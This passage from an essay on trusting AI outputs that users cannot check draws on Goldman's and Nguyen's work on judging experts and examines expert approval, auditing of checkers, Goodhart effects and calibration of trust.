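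- their interests and biases
- their record of being right

Track records are the most useful of these for AI, because a novice can sometimes judge a result without understanding the method. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy can't check an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but they can look at the sky on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, they have a good reason to believe the next one. Checking a random sample of an AI's answers gives users a similar record, as long as someone can eventually determine the right answers.

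The experts' arguments are riskier evidence. Goldman thought a novice might recognise the better expert by how well each one answers objections, and the case for debate between AI models rests partly on the same idea. But training can make a language model more convincing without making it much more accurate.

Agreement among sources is useful only if it adds information. Goldman argued that if every member of a group just repeats what its leader says, a novice learns no more from the group than from the leader. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. Either way, agreement between chatbots adds less than it seems to, since they can make the same mistakes.

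One response is to demand that experts explain themselves in terms everyone can follow. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that this can make experts worse at their jobs. Outsiders often cannot understand experts' reasons, so experts who must justify everything publicly may invent simpler ones, as O'Neill feared. Or they may do only what they can justify to the public, which Nguyen thinks is worse because it changes their decisions as well as their explanations. An experienced nurse might notice that a patient looks unwell before she can say why, and a rule that she must cite a measurement would stop her from acting on it.

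Nguyen still thinks experts should face scrutiny, because transparency also exposes bias and corruption. He sees a conflict that people can only manage by compromise. The legibility tax in prover-verifier games comes from a similar conflict. The FDA's rule reduces the problem by requiring explanations that clinicians can understand, rather than ones that every patient can. But an unusual pattern in the data might predict disease even if a company can't explain it to a clinician.

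### Whether trust targets return

If users can't check an output, they have to decide how far to trust the system or whoever checked it. A defender of trust targets could say that verification support has only postponed the problem. A company that wants people to use its product would still have a reason to make its assurances as convincing as possible.

When users cannot check an AI's outputs themselves, another party can check for them, and this can lead to better decisions than trusting the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an independent expert approves 95% of its correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones. A user who accepts only the approved outputs accepts 78, two of which are wrong, and has a *D* of 0.85 without checking anything.

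But suppose the expert is careless and approves 80% of the wrong outputs. The user then accepts 16 wrong outputs, and *D* falls to 0.15. The outputs carry the same "expert-approved" label either way, so the user can't tell a careful check from a careless one. A company could advertise the label instead of improving the check, and the Goodhart problem would return.

Relying on an expert to check outputs works only if someone can test the expert. An auditor could plant 100 known errors among the outputs. If the expert catches all of them, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the expert misses less than about 3% of errors like those. Users could then judge the auditor by the kinds of evidence Goldman describes, such as whether the company pays the auditor and whether the auditor publishes failures as well as successes.

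Users still need some trust, because they can't test the auditor either. But they have fewer things to trust, and other people can examine those things. Many mathematicians rely on Lean's kernel, so they all have a reason to look for faults in it. A single fault, however, can affect many proofs at once. Xena mentions that Lean has already had a bug of this kind, and Comparator can run a second, separately written kernel as a precaution.

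Having a regulator or a sampling team do the checking helps less with individual decisions. They can tell users how often the system is right, but not whether a particular output is right. That may be enough if errors are rare and do little harm, but when errors are serious, users still need someone who can examine the output in question.

No one can check a prediction about reoffending in advance. A designer can at most show the judge how often people with the same score reoffended, and how many people that figure leaves out because they were never released. This aims to calibrate the judge's trust in the score, which is the right goal in this case.
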